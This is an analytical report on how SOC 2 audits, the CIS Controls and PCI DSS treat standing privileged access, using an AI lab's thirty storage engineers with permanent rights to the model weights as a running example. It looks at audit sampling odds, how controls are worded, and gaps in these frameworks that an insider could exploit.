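The longest part of the report is a table of well over a hundred pages. Each row has a criterion, a control the company wrote, the auditor's test and the result. One control under CC6.1 is "Privileged access to sensitive resources is restricted to authorized personnel." To test it, the auditor asked ANS's head of compliance about privileged access and inspected the lists of privileged users for the network, operating system, database and application. The result was "No exceptions noted."

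These rows do not give the number of privileged users, how long they keep their rights or whether they have used them. The company decides who is authorised, so the auditor can confirm only that the lists match its decisions. The thirty engineers would pass this test, as would three hundred if the company had authorised them all.

ANS reviews its users' access rights once a year. The auditor asked about the review, inspected the completed one, and again found no exceptions. ANS expects Azure to review physical access to data centres four times a year.

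#### An exception and its explanation

An exception is a case where the auditor found that a control had not worked as written. ANS requires its employees to acknowledge the staff handbook and code of conduct every year. The auditor sampled 25 current employees, and none had done so. Management responded that gaps often occur because of sickness and maternity leave, which could explain one or two missing signatures but not all 25. According to the report, the auditor had not examined this response.

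The opinion was still clean. An auditor judges whether the controls as a whole met the criteria, so one failed control may not matter if others serve the same purpose. Here, new employees had signed the handbook when they joined. This reasoning is sensible for a staff handbook, but it also applies to access controls, so a customer who reads only the opinion can miss a control that failed every time the auditor checked it.

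#### Who may read it

The numbered pages are labeled "Proprietary and Confidential", and the auditor restricts the report to ANS, its current and prospective customers and business partners, their auditors, and regulators. These readers must also know enough about the system and its risks to understand the report. Companies usually make outsiders sign a confidentiality agreement before showing them a SOC 2 report. ANS's decision to publish is unusual, and a journalist or member of the public who wants to know about an AI lab will normally see only a statement that the lab's report exists.

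### How many cases the auditor checks

An auditor rarely checks every case. Audit firms have rules of thumb for how many to sample, based on how often the control operates.

If the lab's managers review the list of storage administrators every quarter, the auditor has four reviews a year to sample. *Understanding Your SOC 1 Report*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, covers the related report on financial controls. Its rule is to test 10 per cent of cases, with a minimum of three and a maximum of thirty, which means three of the four reviews. But for a control that operates monthly, Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives two as the usual sample, as does Strike Graph's *SOC 2 Type 2 population and sampling guide* when the control carries moderate risk. Since a quarterly control operates less often, an auditor who follows either of these is unlikely to test more than two of the four reviews.

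If managers skipped one of the four reviews, an auditor who tests three has a 25 per cent chance of missing it, and one who tests two has a 50 per cent chance. A careful auditor would test all four, but customers cannot always tell whether that happened. For example, ANS Group scans its systems for vulnerabilities every quarter, and its auditor tested "a sample of quarters" without stating how many.

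#### Three bad grants in 250

Access grants are more frequent. Say the lab granted 250 new access rights during the year, and three of them had no approval. Linford & Co, an audit firm that says its sample sizes follow the AICPA's sampling guide, starts with a sample of 25 for a population of this size if it expects no failures. KirkpatrickPrice's 10 per cent sample would also be 25.

The auditor leaves out 225 of the 250 grants. She finds nothing wrong if all three bad grants are among the 225, and the chance of that is

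225/250 × 224/249 × 223/248 ≈ 0.73.

So the lab has about a 73 per cent chance of a report with no exceptions for this control. If the auditor finds a bad grant, Linford & Co's method is to extend the sample to 40, and to 60 if she finds a second. The firm would conclude that the control did not work only after a third failure. That would require all three of the lab's bad grants to be among the 60, and the chance of this is little more than 1 per cent.

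Three unapproved grants in 250 may be tolerable for ordinary systems, and auditors do not design the sample to catch them. Linford & Co aims for at least 90 per cent confidence. With 250 grants, a clean sample of 25 supports only the conclusion, at that confidence level, that no more than about 20 lacked approval. Wolters Kluwer warns that auditors regularly see the assumption behind sampling fail, even in large organisations that appear to have strong controls.

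The sample also treats every grant alike, although an unapproved right to the weights matters more than one to the meeting-room calendar. If six of the 250 grants went to new storage administrators, a random sample of 25 would have about a 53 per cent chance of including none of them. An auditor who wants to know about the weights can and should test those six grants separately.

#### Where the list comes from

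The arithmetic assumes that the auditor samples from a complete list of grants. If the lab gives her its 247 approval tickets and she picks 25, she will find an approval every time, because the three unapproved grants have no tickets. She has to sample from the storage service's record of who received which role, and then look for the ticket for each grant.

A complete list of the year's grants leaves out older ones. If 24 of the 30 engineers received their role before the period began, their approvals are not in the population the auditor samples, and only the access review covers their rights.

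#### Controls that software carries out

If software refuses every request that lacks an approval, the auditor can test the rule itself by inspecting the setting and perhaps watching the software refuse a request. According to Strike Graph, automated controls typically need only one sample, whatever their frequency or risk.

Automated controls are usually more reliable than manual ones. In a benchmark of more than 400 control reports issued from 2021 to 2023, KPMG (2024) found that manual controls accounted for 89 per cent of the exceptions in tests of whether controls worked. System access accounted for 17 per cent of exceptions. Almost half of the reports followed ISAE 3402, an international standard for reports on financial controls, so the figures do not describe SOC 2 alone. A single inspection of an automated control, however, shows its setting only on that day. If an administrator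 switched the control off in March and on again in April, the auditor would need the setting's change history to find out.

### What a perfect sample proves

Suppose the auditor tests all 250 grants and finds that a manager approved each one beforehand. This does not show that anyone needed the access, because she tests the control as written, and it did not require managers to establish need.

The same is true of a review. The storage manager marks all thirty names in a spreadsheet "keep" and signs it. The auditor sees a list, a date and a signature. The storage logs might show that only twelve of the thirty had opened the weights in the past three months, which would make the other eighteen obvious candidates for removal. But if the control is worded "The manager reviews the list every quarter", the auditor has no reason to check the logs.

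The rules allow the auditor to do more than inspect a signature. ANS's report describes four ways of testing a control: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control herself. If she repeated the manager's review using the logs and the personnel department's list, she would soon see whether the first review was genuine. But re-performance takes longer than inspecting a signature, and the company pays for the auditor's time.

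### Two control statements for thirty engineers

The lab's result therefore depends largely on the sentence it writes. Under this one, the permanent roles pass:

*The company restricts administrator access to the weight store to authorised storage engineers. The storage manager approves each engineer's access before the IT team grants it, and reviews the list of administrators every quarter.*

The auditor compares the list of administrators with the list of authorised engineers, checks the year's six new grants for approvals and inspects two or three signed reviews. If the paperwork is in order, she notes no exceptions. She could still object that thirty permanent roles are a poor design for CC6.3, which mentions least privilege. The lab would show her its memo, and she would have to decide whether to qualify her opinion over a control like those of many of her other clients.

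Under this second statement, the same thirty roles are an exception:

*No employee has standing permission to read the model weights or to change who can read them. An engineer who needs access requests it for a stated task, a member of the security team approves the request, and the system removes the access within two hours.*

The auditor exports the current permissions and finds thirty storage engineers whose access has no end date. She would record something like "30 of 30 storage engineers had permanent access", which every customer who received the report would see. If the lab had replaced permanent roles with access on request, and its engineers made ten requests a week in total, she would have about 520 requests over a year to sample from. She should also ask for the record of permission changes over the whole period, because the export shows only the permissions on the day she made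 it.

A manager who wants a report without exceptions will prefer the first statement, just as she would prefer a vague policy in an ISO 27001 audit. She also has a legitimate reason, because a company that promises more than it can deliver misleads its customers.

### The case for reading the report

Under SOC 2, a company describes its controls, and an independent firm checks them and reports the failures in writing. Accountants can fairly reply to some of this criticism that SOC 2 never guaranteed the best possible controls. A customer's security team that reads "restricted to authorized personnel" can see that the company has claimed nothing about time limits, and can ask how many people are authorised. An ISO 27001 certificate does not give customers even that much information. According to EY, the AICPA's 2022 guidance stresses sufficient detail about the company's main commitments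 and discourages companies from merely pointing to documents published elsewhere.

Letting companies write their own controls also makes sense, because an AI lab may know better than the AICPA how to protect a ten-terabyte file of model weights.

This answer works for a customer who can get the report and knows how to read it. A large bank that buys AI services has staff who can read it, and it can refuse to sign until the lab answers their questions. A small customer may have nobody who will read 145 pages. Most of the people who might suffer if someone stole the weights are not customers at all. They have to rely on the bank to ask about the weights, but the bank's main concern is its own data.

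### Adding criteria, or commissioning a test

A SOC 2 report that also covers criteria from outside the AICPA's list is often called SOC 2+. Suppliers to hospitals, for example, use it to add requirements on health data. The auditor has to judge whether the added criteria are clear and complete enough to measure against, which isn't necessary for the AICPA's own criteria because they count as suitable by definition.

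A lab could add a criterion based on RAND's third security level: "Nobody has persistent access to the model weights." The auditor would then have to give an opinion on whether the lab met it, and a control that restricted access to authorised engineers would not be enough, however well it worked. The lab could drop the criterion the following year, but a customer who compared the two reports would notice.

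The AICPA also offers SOC for Cybersecurity, an examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, the company remains responsible for controls that its suppliers operate and cannot carve them out, and the report is suitable for general readers. A company would find it harder to leave the weights out of this examination, although it can narrow the examination to one system or business unit. The published report contains an opinion but no list of tests, so readers would still not learn how many people have access.

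The most direct method is an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The lab and whoever wants the information settle on a list of checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports what she found. She gives no opinion. For standing access, the list could be short:

1. On twelve dates that the accountant chooses without notice, export the permissions on every store of model weights. Count the people whose right to read the weights, or to change who may read them, has no end date.
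2. For every temporary grant during the year, calculate how long it lasted and report the longest.
3. For every temporary grant, check that the person who approved it was not the person who requested it.

The accountant can use a short program to run the second and third checks on all 520 requests instead of a sample. The findings would be numbers, such as "30 people on each of the twelve dates", and the lab could not improve them by rewording a control. The profession's current rules allow the accountant to issue such a report for general use, so the lab could publish it.

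The first check depends on a complete list of where the lab stores its weights, and the accountant gets that list from the lab. If a research team keeps a spare copy on an unlisted cluster, her count of people with access won't cover that copy.

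## CIS Controls: administrator accounts, review intervals and self-assessment

ISO 27001 and SOC 2 let each company decide how often to review access, while the CIS Critical Security Controls set specific intervals. In version 8.1, CIS (2025) asks companies to check their accounts every quarter, disable any account after 45 days without use, and review privileges at least once a year.

The Controls cover 18 topics, such as data protection and account management, and break each one down into specific actions called safeguards. There are 153 safeguards in all, according to Bastion's *CIS Controls v8*. In early versions companies worked through the list in order, and small ones sometimes got stuck before they reached essentials such as backups. CIS now sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups, each of which includes the one before:

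- IG1 has 56 safeguards that every company should adopt. CIS has in mind small and medium-sized companies with little security expertise and data of low sensitivity.
- IG2 adds 74, for companies that employ IT staff and often hold sensitive client data.
- IG3 adds the remaining 23, for companies with specialist security staff, where a successful attack could do significant harm to the public.

An AI lab with valuable weights fits the description of IG3, but CIS calls the groups "self-assessed categories", so the lab decides for itself which one it belongs to. It might be tempted to choose IG1, because CIS claims in *Top Hurdles for MSSPs and One Shining Solution* that IG1 alone can defend a company against at least 75 per cent of the techniques associated with five kinds of attack, including "insider and privilege misuse". That figure comes from CIS's own model and counts techniques, not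 attacks. An engineer who copies the weights with her own permissions needs hardly any technique, so the figure doesn't show whether IG1 would stop her.

### Nine safeguards and their intervals

| Safeguard | Lowest group | What CIS asks for | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Account inventory | IG1 | List all user, administrator and service accounts, and check that each active one is authorised | At least quarterly |
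| 5.3 Dormant accounts | IG1 | Delete or disable unused accounts, where the system supports it | After 45 days of inactivity |
| 5.4 Administrator accounts | IG1 | Keep administrator rights in separate accounts, and use an ordinary account for email and browsing | None |
| 5.5 Service accounts | IG2 | Record an owner, purpose and review date for each, and check that it is authorised | At least quarterly |
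| 6.1 Granting access | IG1 | Follow a documented process when someone joins or changes role | At each event |
| 6.2 Revoking access | IG1 | Follow a process for disabling accounts when someone leaves, loses rights or changes role | Immediately |
| 6.5 Multi-factor login | IG1 | Require it for all administrator accounts, where the system supports it | None |
| 6.8 Role-based access | IG3 | Document the rights each role needs, and check that all privileges are authorised | At least yearly |
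| 12.8 Separate machines | IG3 | Do administrative work on computers separated from the main network, with no internet access | None |

### Whether an account should exist, and what it may do

The quarterly check in 5.1 covers whether an account should exist, but not what it may do, which is left to the yearly review in 6.8. Suppose two of the lab's thirty storage engineers moved to other teams in the spring and kept their right to read the weights. They still work for the lab, so their accounts are authorised and pass every quarterly check. If the revocation process under 6.2 failed when they moved, the lab may not notice their remaining access until the yearly review. A company that places itself in IG1 or IG2 does not have to do that review.

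Safeguard 5.4 can shorten the delay, but only if the lab creates a separate administrator account for each job. A storage engineer's storage account then has no reason to exist after she moves to another team, and the next quarterly check should catch it. The average delay falls from about six months to six and a half weeks. If she has a single administrator account for everything and her new team also needs her to have one, the account remains legitimate and still has the storage right.

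Under Safeguard 6.8, the reviewer checks that privileges are "authorized", which is as weak a test as in many SOC 2 controls. The first half of the safeguard is stronger, because it requires the company to document the access rights "necessary for each role". To give storage engineers read access to the weights, a lab would have to document that they need it. A reviewer could dispute that, because someone who manages disk space and backups may not need permission to open the files.

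CIS treats service accounts, which a lab's servers use to read the weights, almost as strictly as people's accounts. It warns that teams often share service accounts and that companies sometimes discover one only during an audit.

### No expiry date

None of the safeguards in Controls 5, 6 or 12 requires a privileged right to expire. The inventory in 5.1 should include "start/stop dates", but a permanent employee's stop date may be the day she leaves. Safeguard 6.1 also does not require two-party authorization, in which a second person approves a request.

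The closest the CIS Controls come to expiring access is the 45-day inactivity rule in Safeguard 5.3. If only twelve of the thirty engineers had used their administrator accounts in the past three months, the lab would have to disable the other eighteen accounts. Standing access would fall from 5,040 account-hours a week to 12 × 168 = 2,016. But an engineer who signs in once a month to check disk space keeps her account active, even if she never opens the weights.

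CIS does mention temporary access in the explanatory text before the safeguards in Control 6. It notes that "there might be more granular or temporary access based on circumstance" and describes tools that issue a one-time password each time someone uses a privileged account. But this text is background, and companies assess themselves against the safeguards. Microsoft's "N/A" for standing access in version 8 therefore still fits version 8.1, in which CIS clarified some wording but kept the spirit of each safeguard.

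### The Benchmarks

CIS also publishes the CIS Benchmarks, which are easy to confuse with the Controls. Each Benchmark is a configuration guide for one product. In its June 2026 notice, CIS (2026) listed 21 new or updated Benchmarks, including those for Microsoft 365, Google Cloud and Ubuntu.

The Microsoft 365 guide contains the rule that the Controls lack. The security vendor Tenable reproduces it as *5.3.1 (L2) Ensure 'Privileged Identity Management' is used to manage roles*, which tells companies to "remove permanent members from privileged Office 365 roles" and make them eligible instead. Eligible administrators activate the role through just-in-time elevation, which requires them to log in again, give a reason and state how long they expect to need it.

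The recommendation lists 24 roles that companies should check at a minimum. They cover Microsoft's directory and office services, such as Exchange and Teams, but not Azure storage, where a lab might keep its weights. The lab could extend the rule to that storage, since Microsoft's *Define a privileged access strategy for administrative users* lists just-in-time access to Azure resources as a feature of the same software. The lab would also need to redirect the alerts. By default they go to permanent administrators, so nobody may receive them once none remain.

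#### Two levels

Companies can follow a Benchmark at Level 1, the core baseline, or at Level 2, which adds settings that may disrupt normal work (Barrett, 2026, *What's New*). In the Microsoft 365 Benchmark, the rule against permanent roles is Level 2. It is not one of the two recommendations that CIS removed in version 7.0.0, released on 19 May 2026.

Tenable's *5.3.4 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Global Administrator role activation* describes a Level 1 rule that requires someone else's approval before an administrator can activate the most powerful role. A company that stops at Level 1 could follow this rule and get no protection from it if all its administrators hold the role permanently and never need to activate it.

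Barrett reports that version 7.0.0 cut the number of required approvers from two to one for the two most powerful roles, and suggests that companies may want to keep the stricter setting. One approver is still enough for two-party authorization.

Under the new version, passwords and certificates that applications use to log in should last no more than 180 days at Level 2. Only the credential expires, so an application that renews its certificate on time keeps its access indefinitely.

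#### Counting owners in Azure

Tenable's *5.27 Ensure there are between 2 and 3 subscription owners* reproduces a recommendation for Azure. An Owner has full control over a subscription, which is a company's account or part of it, and can give roles to other people. The lab would exceed the limit if all thirty of its engineers were Owners. The limit would not apply to engineers whose role only let them read stored files, although they could still copy the weights.

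A lab can adopt the Controls without following any of these rules. Safeguard 4.1 requires a documented process for configuring systems securely but does not name the Benchmarks. When a company says it "follows CIS", a customer should ask whether it means the Controls or a Benchmark, and if a Benchmark, which product and level.

### Who checks

A company can measure itself against the Controls without an outside auditor. Presidio's *Unpacking the CIS 20 Now the 18* mentions a CIS Controls Self-Assessment Tool, and CIS publishes a specification with a formula for scoring each safeguard.

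Some formulas measure what happens in practice. The score for 6.5 is the share of administrator accounts that require multi-factor login, so a lab that had set it up for 27 of its 30 engineers would score 90 per cent. Other formulas mostly measure paperwork. For 6.2, the assessor checks that the company has a process for revoking access and that it covers termination, loss of rights and change of role. A lab whose written process covers all three would score 100 per cent, even if the two engineers who moved could still read the weights.

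Under the formula for 6.8, a company whose last review was more than twelve months ago scores zero. Otherwise its score is the share of accounts that have an assigned role. If all thirty engineers have the role "storage administrator", they count as thirty correct accounts, whether or not that role should include the right to read the weights.

Self-assessment suits a company that wants to find its own weaknesses. When nobody outside sees the result, the company has no reason to word its policies vaguely or choose an easy Implementation Group. It does have a reason once it shows customers the score, which no outsider has checked.

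#### Accreditation for assessors

A company that wants an outside opinion can hire an assessor. CIS runs an accreditation scheme with CREST, an international non-profit for the cybersecurity industry, for firms that help others apply the Controls or assess how well they have done so. According to CREST's *CIS Controls Accreditation*, an applicant must show its insurance, policies and way of handling client data, and its assessors must hold one of two approved qualifications. Accreditation lasts twelve months, with a shorter check each year and a full one every third year, and costs 2,500 US dollars a year, or 1,500 for CREST members.

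The accreditation applies to the assessor, not to the companies it assesses, but even the firms involved blur this. Packetlabs, a security company, announced that it was "CIS Security Controls certified" after it gained accreditation. In the same announcement, a CIS executive said accreditation lets the firm show its own security meets the Controls. The tasks that CREST lists publicly include the firm's information security policies but focus on how it runs assessments. They do not include scoring the firm against the 153 safeguards.

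An AI developer that says it follows the CIS Controls therefore tells customers little unless it also states the version, the implementation group, the date and who did the assessment. Even an accredited assessor using CIS's formulas would give the thirty permanent roles a good score.

### The thirty engineers in IG3

The lab already has multi-factor login. If it placed itself in IG3 and set out to meet all nine safeguards, it would also have to give each engineer a separate administrator account, check its list of accounts every quarter, disable idle accounts and document what the storage role needs.

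The largest change would be Safeguard 12.8, under which the engineers would do administrative work on separate computers with no internet access. Malware from an email on an engineer's ordinary laptop would no longer run on the machine where she is logged in as an administrator, so her session would be much harder to steal. The safeguard allows logical as well as physical separation, so the lab might use a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the same laptop. That protects less, because an intruder who controls the laptop can often watch what happens inside the virtual machine.

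A computer without internet access would make it harder for a dishonest engineer to upload the weights directly. But her administrator role may let her copy them to another storage folder or give another account permission to read them, and she could collect them that way.

If all thirty engineers use their accounts regularly, the lab still has 5,040 account-hours of standing access a week, and it can meet all nine safeguards without reducing that figure.

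The lab could have an outside auditor test it against CIS's figures by adding the 45-day rule and the quarterly check to its ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability or its SOC 2 controls. For the weights, it would do better to adopt the Microsoft 365 Benchmark's rule against permanent roles, because an engineer can copy a one-terabyte model in 13 minutes and the next yearly review may be months away.

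## PCI DSS: six-monthly reviews and time limits on some accounts

The CIS Controls and PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, both set intervals for checking accounts. A company can grade itself against the CIS Controls without showing anyone the result, but a company that takes card payments may have to prove to its bank that it keeps to the PCI DSS intervals. PCI DSS also puts time limits on some kinds of privileged access, but not on the kind that the thirty storage engineers hold, which is a permanent right attached to a named employee's account.

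### What the standard protects and who imposes it

The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* is 4.0.1 (2024). It protects cardholder data, meaning the card number and any name, expiry date or service code that a company keeps with it. It also protects sensitive authentication data, such as PINs and the security code printed on the card. A company may store card numbers if it makes them unreadable, for example by encrypting them. A company that doesn't issue cards must not keep PINs or security codes after the bank has authorised the payment, even if they are encrypted.

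The Council writes the standard, but card brands such as Visa, along with acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for shops), decide who must comply and who must prove that they do.

Some requirements introduced in version 4 counted as best practice until 31 March 2025 and have been mandatory since. Version 4.0.1 made no additions or removals to the requirements in 4.0, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. The Council took comments on the current version from 3 June to 20 July 2026, according to a vendor's summary, Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, so another revision may follow.

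### How a company shows that it complies

In a full assessment, an assessor tests the company against the standard and writes a Report on Compliance. A company can fill in a Self-Assessment Questionnaire instead if its acquirer allows it. In either case, the company declares the result in an Attestation of Compliance.

The assessor is often a Qualified Security Assessor from an outside firm that has signed an agreement with the Council. Some card brands and acquirers also accept an Internal Security Assessor, who works for the company being assessed, so an attestation does not always mean that an outsider has looked at the systems.

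One public example is the Airline Tariff Publishing Company's (ATPCO's) *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2025). According to its cover page, the assessment ended on 29 August 2025 and the report is dated 5 September 2025. The title shows that the form belongs to a full report, not a questionnaire.

The Council considers the full report, but not the attestation, potentially sensitive. It expects service providers to give customers the attestation on request. Customers can also ask for the relevant sections of the report, with confidential parts redacted.

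If a company has only scheduled a control for a later date, a PCI DSS assessor must treat the requirement as not in place. But under ISO 27001, a company can list a control as planned in its Statement of Applicability and still receive a certificate.

### Granting and reviewing access

Requirement 7 covers who gets access. Under 7.2.1, a company must define an access model that ties each person's rights to their job and gives them the least privileges the job requires. Under 7.2.2, it must assign rights that way to its users, explicitly including privileged users. This is stricter than SOC 2, which only requires a company to consider least privilege. But the company still decides what each job requires. The assessor reads its policies, examines people's access settings and interviews the managers responsible.

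Under 7.2.3, authorised staff must approve the privileges. Assessors compare the privileges that accounts actually have with the documented approvals, so they would find a grant without an approval if they examine that account. They would also find a missing approval for an engineer who received her role six years ago, because 7.2.3 covers existing privileges as well as those granted in the past year.

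Since 31 March 2025, Requirement 7.2.4 has obliged companies to review all user accounts and their privileges, including those of suppliers, at least once every six months. The review checks that access still suits each person's job. The company must deal with any access that does not, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. This is a better test than the yearly CIS review, which checks only that privileges are "authorized". But the assessor checks the review by interviewing staff and examining the documented results, so a signed list with "keep" beside thirty names might still pass.

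The Council defines six months as 180 to 184 days, or the same day of each sixth month. A company that reviews late can still pass, but it must have a documented process that alerts it to the missed review, establishes the cause, completes the review as soon as possible and records all this. A company that simply forgot has not met the requirement. The first time an assessor checks a company against 7.2.4, one review in the latest six months is enough, provided the company has written procedures for continuing the reviews. In later years, the company must show a review for each six-month period.

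Under six-monthly reviews, an engineer who changes teams keeps her unneeded storage role for about 13 weeks on average, half as long as under yearly reviews. Requirement 8.2.5 says companies must immediately remove the access of people who leave. When people change jobs within the company, checking their access at the time of the move is only optional guidance. An assessor who found the engineer still holding the old role could object under 7.2.2, since her new job does not require it.

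Requirements 7.2.5 and 7.2.5.1, also mandatory since 31 March 2025, cover application and system accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems. The company must give each account only the privileges its program needs and review those privileges "periodically". Under the PCI DSS definition of this word, the company chooses the interval but must support its choice with a written risk analysis and show that reviews at that interval are effective. The text of ISO 27001 sets no such conditions on a lab that writes "periodically" into its policy.

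Requirement 7.2.6 restricts direct access to stored card data. Ordinary users must go through an application or another program that limits what each role can do, such as a call-centre screen that shows one customer's record at a time. Only the responsible administrators may query the database directly. The Council explains that misuse of direct queries has regularly caused breaches.

### Accounts and logins

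Time limits appear in Requirement 8. Under 8.2.2, a company must prevent the use of shared accounts such as "root" unless an exceptional circumstance makes it necessary, and the use must end when the circumstance does. Management must explicitly approve the use, and the company must document the reason, confirm who is logging in and be able to trace each action to that person. The Council gives the example of an emergency login after all other methods have failed. In effect, shared accounts are subject to just-in-time elevation with a second person's approval.

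Under 8.2.6, the company must remove or disable accounts within 90 days of inactivity, twice as long as the CIS Controls allow.

Requirement 8.2.7 covers suppliers who connect remotely to maintain a system. The company may enable their accounts only for the period needed, must disable them when they are not in use, and must watch for unexpected activity. The period needed can be long, because the guidance allows for suppliers who need access around the clock. It advises companies to document, justify and monitor that access.

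Requirement 8.4.1 makes multi-factor login mandatory for administrators who reach the card systems over a network. Since 31 March 2025, 8.4.2 has extended this to nearly everyone else who logs in to those systems.

Requirement 8.6.1 restricts people's use of system accounts, which programs use to log in. A person who knows a program's password may be able to log in as the program, and the log would then show the program's name instead of hers. The company must prevent this except in an exceptional circumstance, under the same conditions as for shared accounts. This rule also became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

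### Keys and logs

The strictest rule about a second person concerns encryption keys. Requirement 3.7.6 applies only when staff handle readable keys by hand, for example to load one into a machine. The company must then use both split knowledge, in which each person holds a part of the key that reveals nothing about the rest, and dual control, in which at least two people have to authenticate before anybody can use the key. The guidance describes a scheme in which any two of three parts can rebuild the key, so a person who has held one part should never receive another, even after handing over the first.

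Under 10.2.1.2, logs must capture every action by anyone with administrative access, including a person who logs in as a system account. Under 10.4.1, the company must review the logs of systems that hold card data at least once a day, weekends and holidays included. It must keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis.

### Which accounts have a time limit

| Account | Can the access be permanent? | Approval | Review or shut-off |
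|---|---|---|---|
| Named employee administrator | Yes | Documented approval of the privilege (7.2.3) | Review every six months (7.2.4); disabled within 90 days of inactivity (8.2.6) |
| Shared account | No, only while the exceptional circumstance lasts (8.2.2) | Management explicitly approves the use | Use ends with the circumstance |
| Supplier's remote account | No, only for the period needed (8.2.7) | Documented approval of the privilege | Disabled when not in use; review every six months |
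| System account, used by a program | Yes | Documented approval of the privilege | Review at an interval the company justifies (7.2.5.1) |
| System account, used by a person | No, only while the exceptional circumstance lasts (8.6.1) | Management explicitly approves the use | Use ends with the circumstance |

PCI DSS sets time limits on shared accounts, on system accounts when a person uses them, and on suppliers' remote access, but not on named employees' accounts. A program can keep its access for years, although the guidance suggests restricting the hours in which it runs. A contractor who works in the office on an account in her own name falls under the same rules as an employee.

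PCI DSS sets explicit time limits in 8.2.2, 8.2.7 and 8.6.1, but no comparable limit on the rights of named administrators. For them, it puts just-in-time elevation in the guidance to 7.2.2, as something companies "may wish to consider". It does limit how long administrators can be exempt from multi-factor login, under 8.5.1. Someone could argue that 7.2.2 already limits how long named administrators can hold their rights. If an engineer needs to read the data for two hours a month, then permission to read it all month is arguably more than the least privilege her job requires. An assessor might accept this argument, but the rest of the text makes it hard to insist on.

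Microsoft presents its software for activating roles on request, with an approval step, as a way to meet Requirement 7, but a company could also meet it with a signed form and a permanent role. So the "N/A" that Microsoft's benchmark gives version 3.2.1 for standing access would still fairly describe how version 4.0.1 treats named administrators.

The pattern makes sense for card data. The stated objective of both 8.2.2 and 8.6.1 is that the company can attribute each action to an individual. When an employee uses her own account, the log already shows who acted. If she steals card numbers, the company can find out which ones, and the banks can cancel them. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, so knowing afterwards who took them is worth much less.

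### Other ways to meet the review requirement

A company can meet most PCI DSS requirements in more than one way. The six-monthly review in 7.2.4 shows how.

Under the defined approach, the company carries out the review as written and the assessor follows the tests in the standard.

Under the customized approach, a company can use its own method if it meets the Council's stated objective for the requirement. For 7.2.4, the objective is that management periodically verifies that privileges are correct and the company fixes any errors, with no mention of six months. Suppose a company's software compares the storage role with the personnel database every night and removes anyone who has changed teams, and the storage manager checks the list every month in a short meeting. The company could argue that this meets the objective without a formal review of all accounts.

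The company would have to document the method, analyse its risks, test it and collect evidence that it keeps working. The assessor, who must not have helped design the method, would then devise her own tests. The Council expects a customized control to give at least as much security as the written requirement, so a company could not use this approach merely to review once a year. Companies that fill in the questionnaire cannot use it unless they pay for a full report. Companies that a card brand or acquirer has singled out for extra checks cannot use it either, because a nearly identical rule that applies to them, A3.4.1, does not allow it.

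Compensating controls are for companies that cannot meet a requirement as written because of a genuine technical or business constraint. For example, an old database might be unable to list its users' rights, so the company cannot review them. The company could put the database behind a gateway and have each person's access through it expire every month unless a manager renews it. The assessor has to judge every year whether this is enough. The control must go beyond what PCI DSS already requires for that system, so multi-factor login would not count if it is already required. A compensating control also cannot make up for a past failure, such as a review the company skipped two quarters ago.

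### Model weights and the cardholder data environment

All these rules apply within a defined scope. It centres on the cardholder data environment, which consists of the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, plus any systems with unrestricted connections to them. It also includes systems that could affect the security of that data, such as the server that checks administrators' logins. Model weights are not card data, so storing them does not in itself bring a system into scope.

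It could come into scope because of how the network is built. Companies don't have to separate their card systems from the rest of the network, but if they don't, the entire network is in scope. To exclude a system, a company must isolate it so well that an intruder who took it over could not affect the security of card data. An AI lab has good reason to do this, because it reduces the cost of the assessment and the risk to its customers' cards.

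If a lab ran everything on one undivided network, it would have to review its storage administrators' access every six months, because the weight store would be in scope. Properly separating its payment systems would make the lab more secure but could leave the weight store out of the assessment. Even on the undivided network, the rule on direct queries, 7.2.6, would not protect the weights, because it covers only stored card data.

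A PCI DSS assessment may still cover some people who can reach the weights. If the same login server controls access to the payment systems and the weight store, the assessment covers that server and its administrators, who might be able to give themselves access to the weights. PCI DSS would require the lab to review their accounts every six months, even if nobody assessed the weight store.

### Replacing "cardholder data" with "model weights"

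Suppose a customer asked the lab with thirty permanent administrators to follow PCI DSS with "model weights" in place of "cardholder data". The rules on card numbers would carry over well. The lab would store the weights in as few places as possible, encrypt them and control who can read them. The rule that companies must delete PINs after use would not carry over, because the lab needs the weights to run the model.

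It already has multi-factor login and logs of every access. It would have to make these changes:

- **Find every copy.** Under 12.5.2, a company confirms its scope every year by identifying all locations and flows of the protected data, and the assessor checks that it did so accurately. The lab would have to look for the copy that a research team left on another cluster.
- **Review the administrators every six months.** It now does so "occasionally". The two engineers who moved to other teams should lose their role at the next review, if the manager looks properly.
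- **Disable idle accounts after 90 days.** An engineer who signs in every two months would lose her account under the CIS rule but keep it under this one.
- **Stop direct access by researchers.** Only the responsible administrators could open the files. Everyone else would have to use a program that, for example, runs the model and returns its answers. If researchers currently copy weights to their own machines, this would be the most disruptive change, and it resembles the restricted interface that RAND recommends at its third security level.
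- **Stop staff logging in as service accounts.** The accounts that load weights onto servers would be off limits to people except in an approved emergency. Otherwise an engineer who lost her own access could use one of these instead.
- **Read the logs every day and protect them.** If the lab keeps its logs in the same storage as the weights, all thirty administrators can read them. Under 10.3.1, only people whose job requires it may do so.

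The lab could leave the thirty permanent roles as they are if each engineer's job description covers the weight store, each engineer has a documented approval and uses the account at least once every 90 days, and management signs the review twice a year. The lab would still have 5,040 account-hours of standing access a week. None of these requirements caps the number of administrators or makes anyone approve individual copies of the weights.

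The rules that look most helpful would not prevent a theft. Dual control protects keys that people handle manually, but a cloud storage service usually decrypts files automatically for any authorised administrator, so one engineer could copy the weights without touching the key. Requirement 8.2.8 makes users log in again after 15 idle minutes, but a screensaver that locks the laptop meets that rule and does not stop a thief from using a session token already copied from it. A daily log review might reveal the theft the next morning, after the thief had finished copying.

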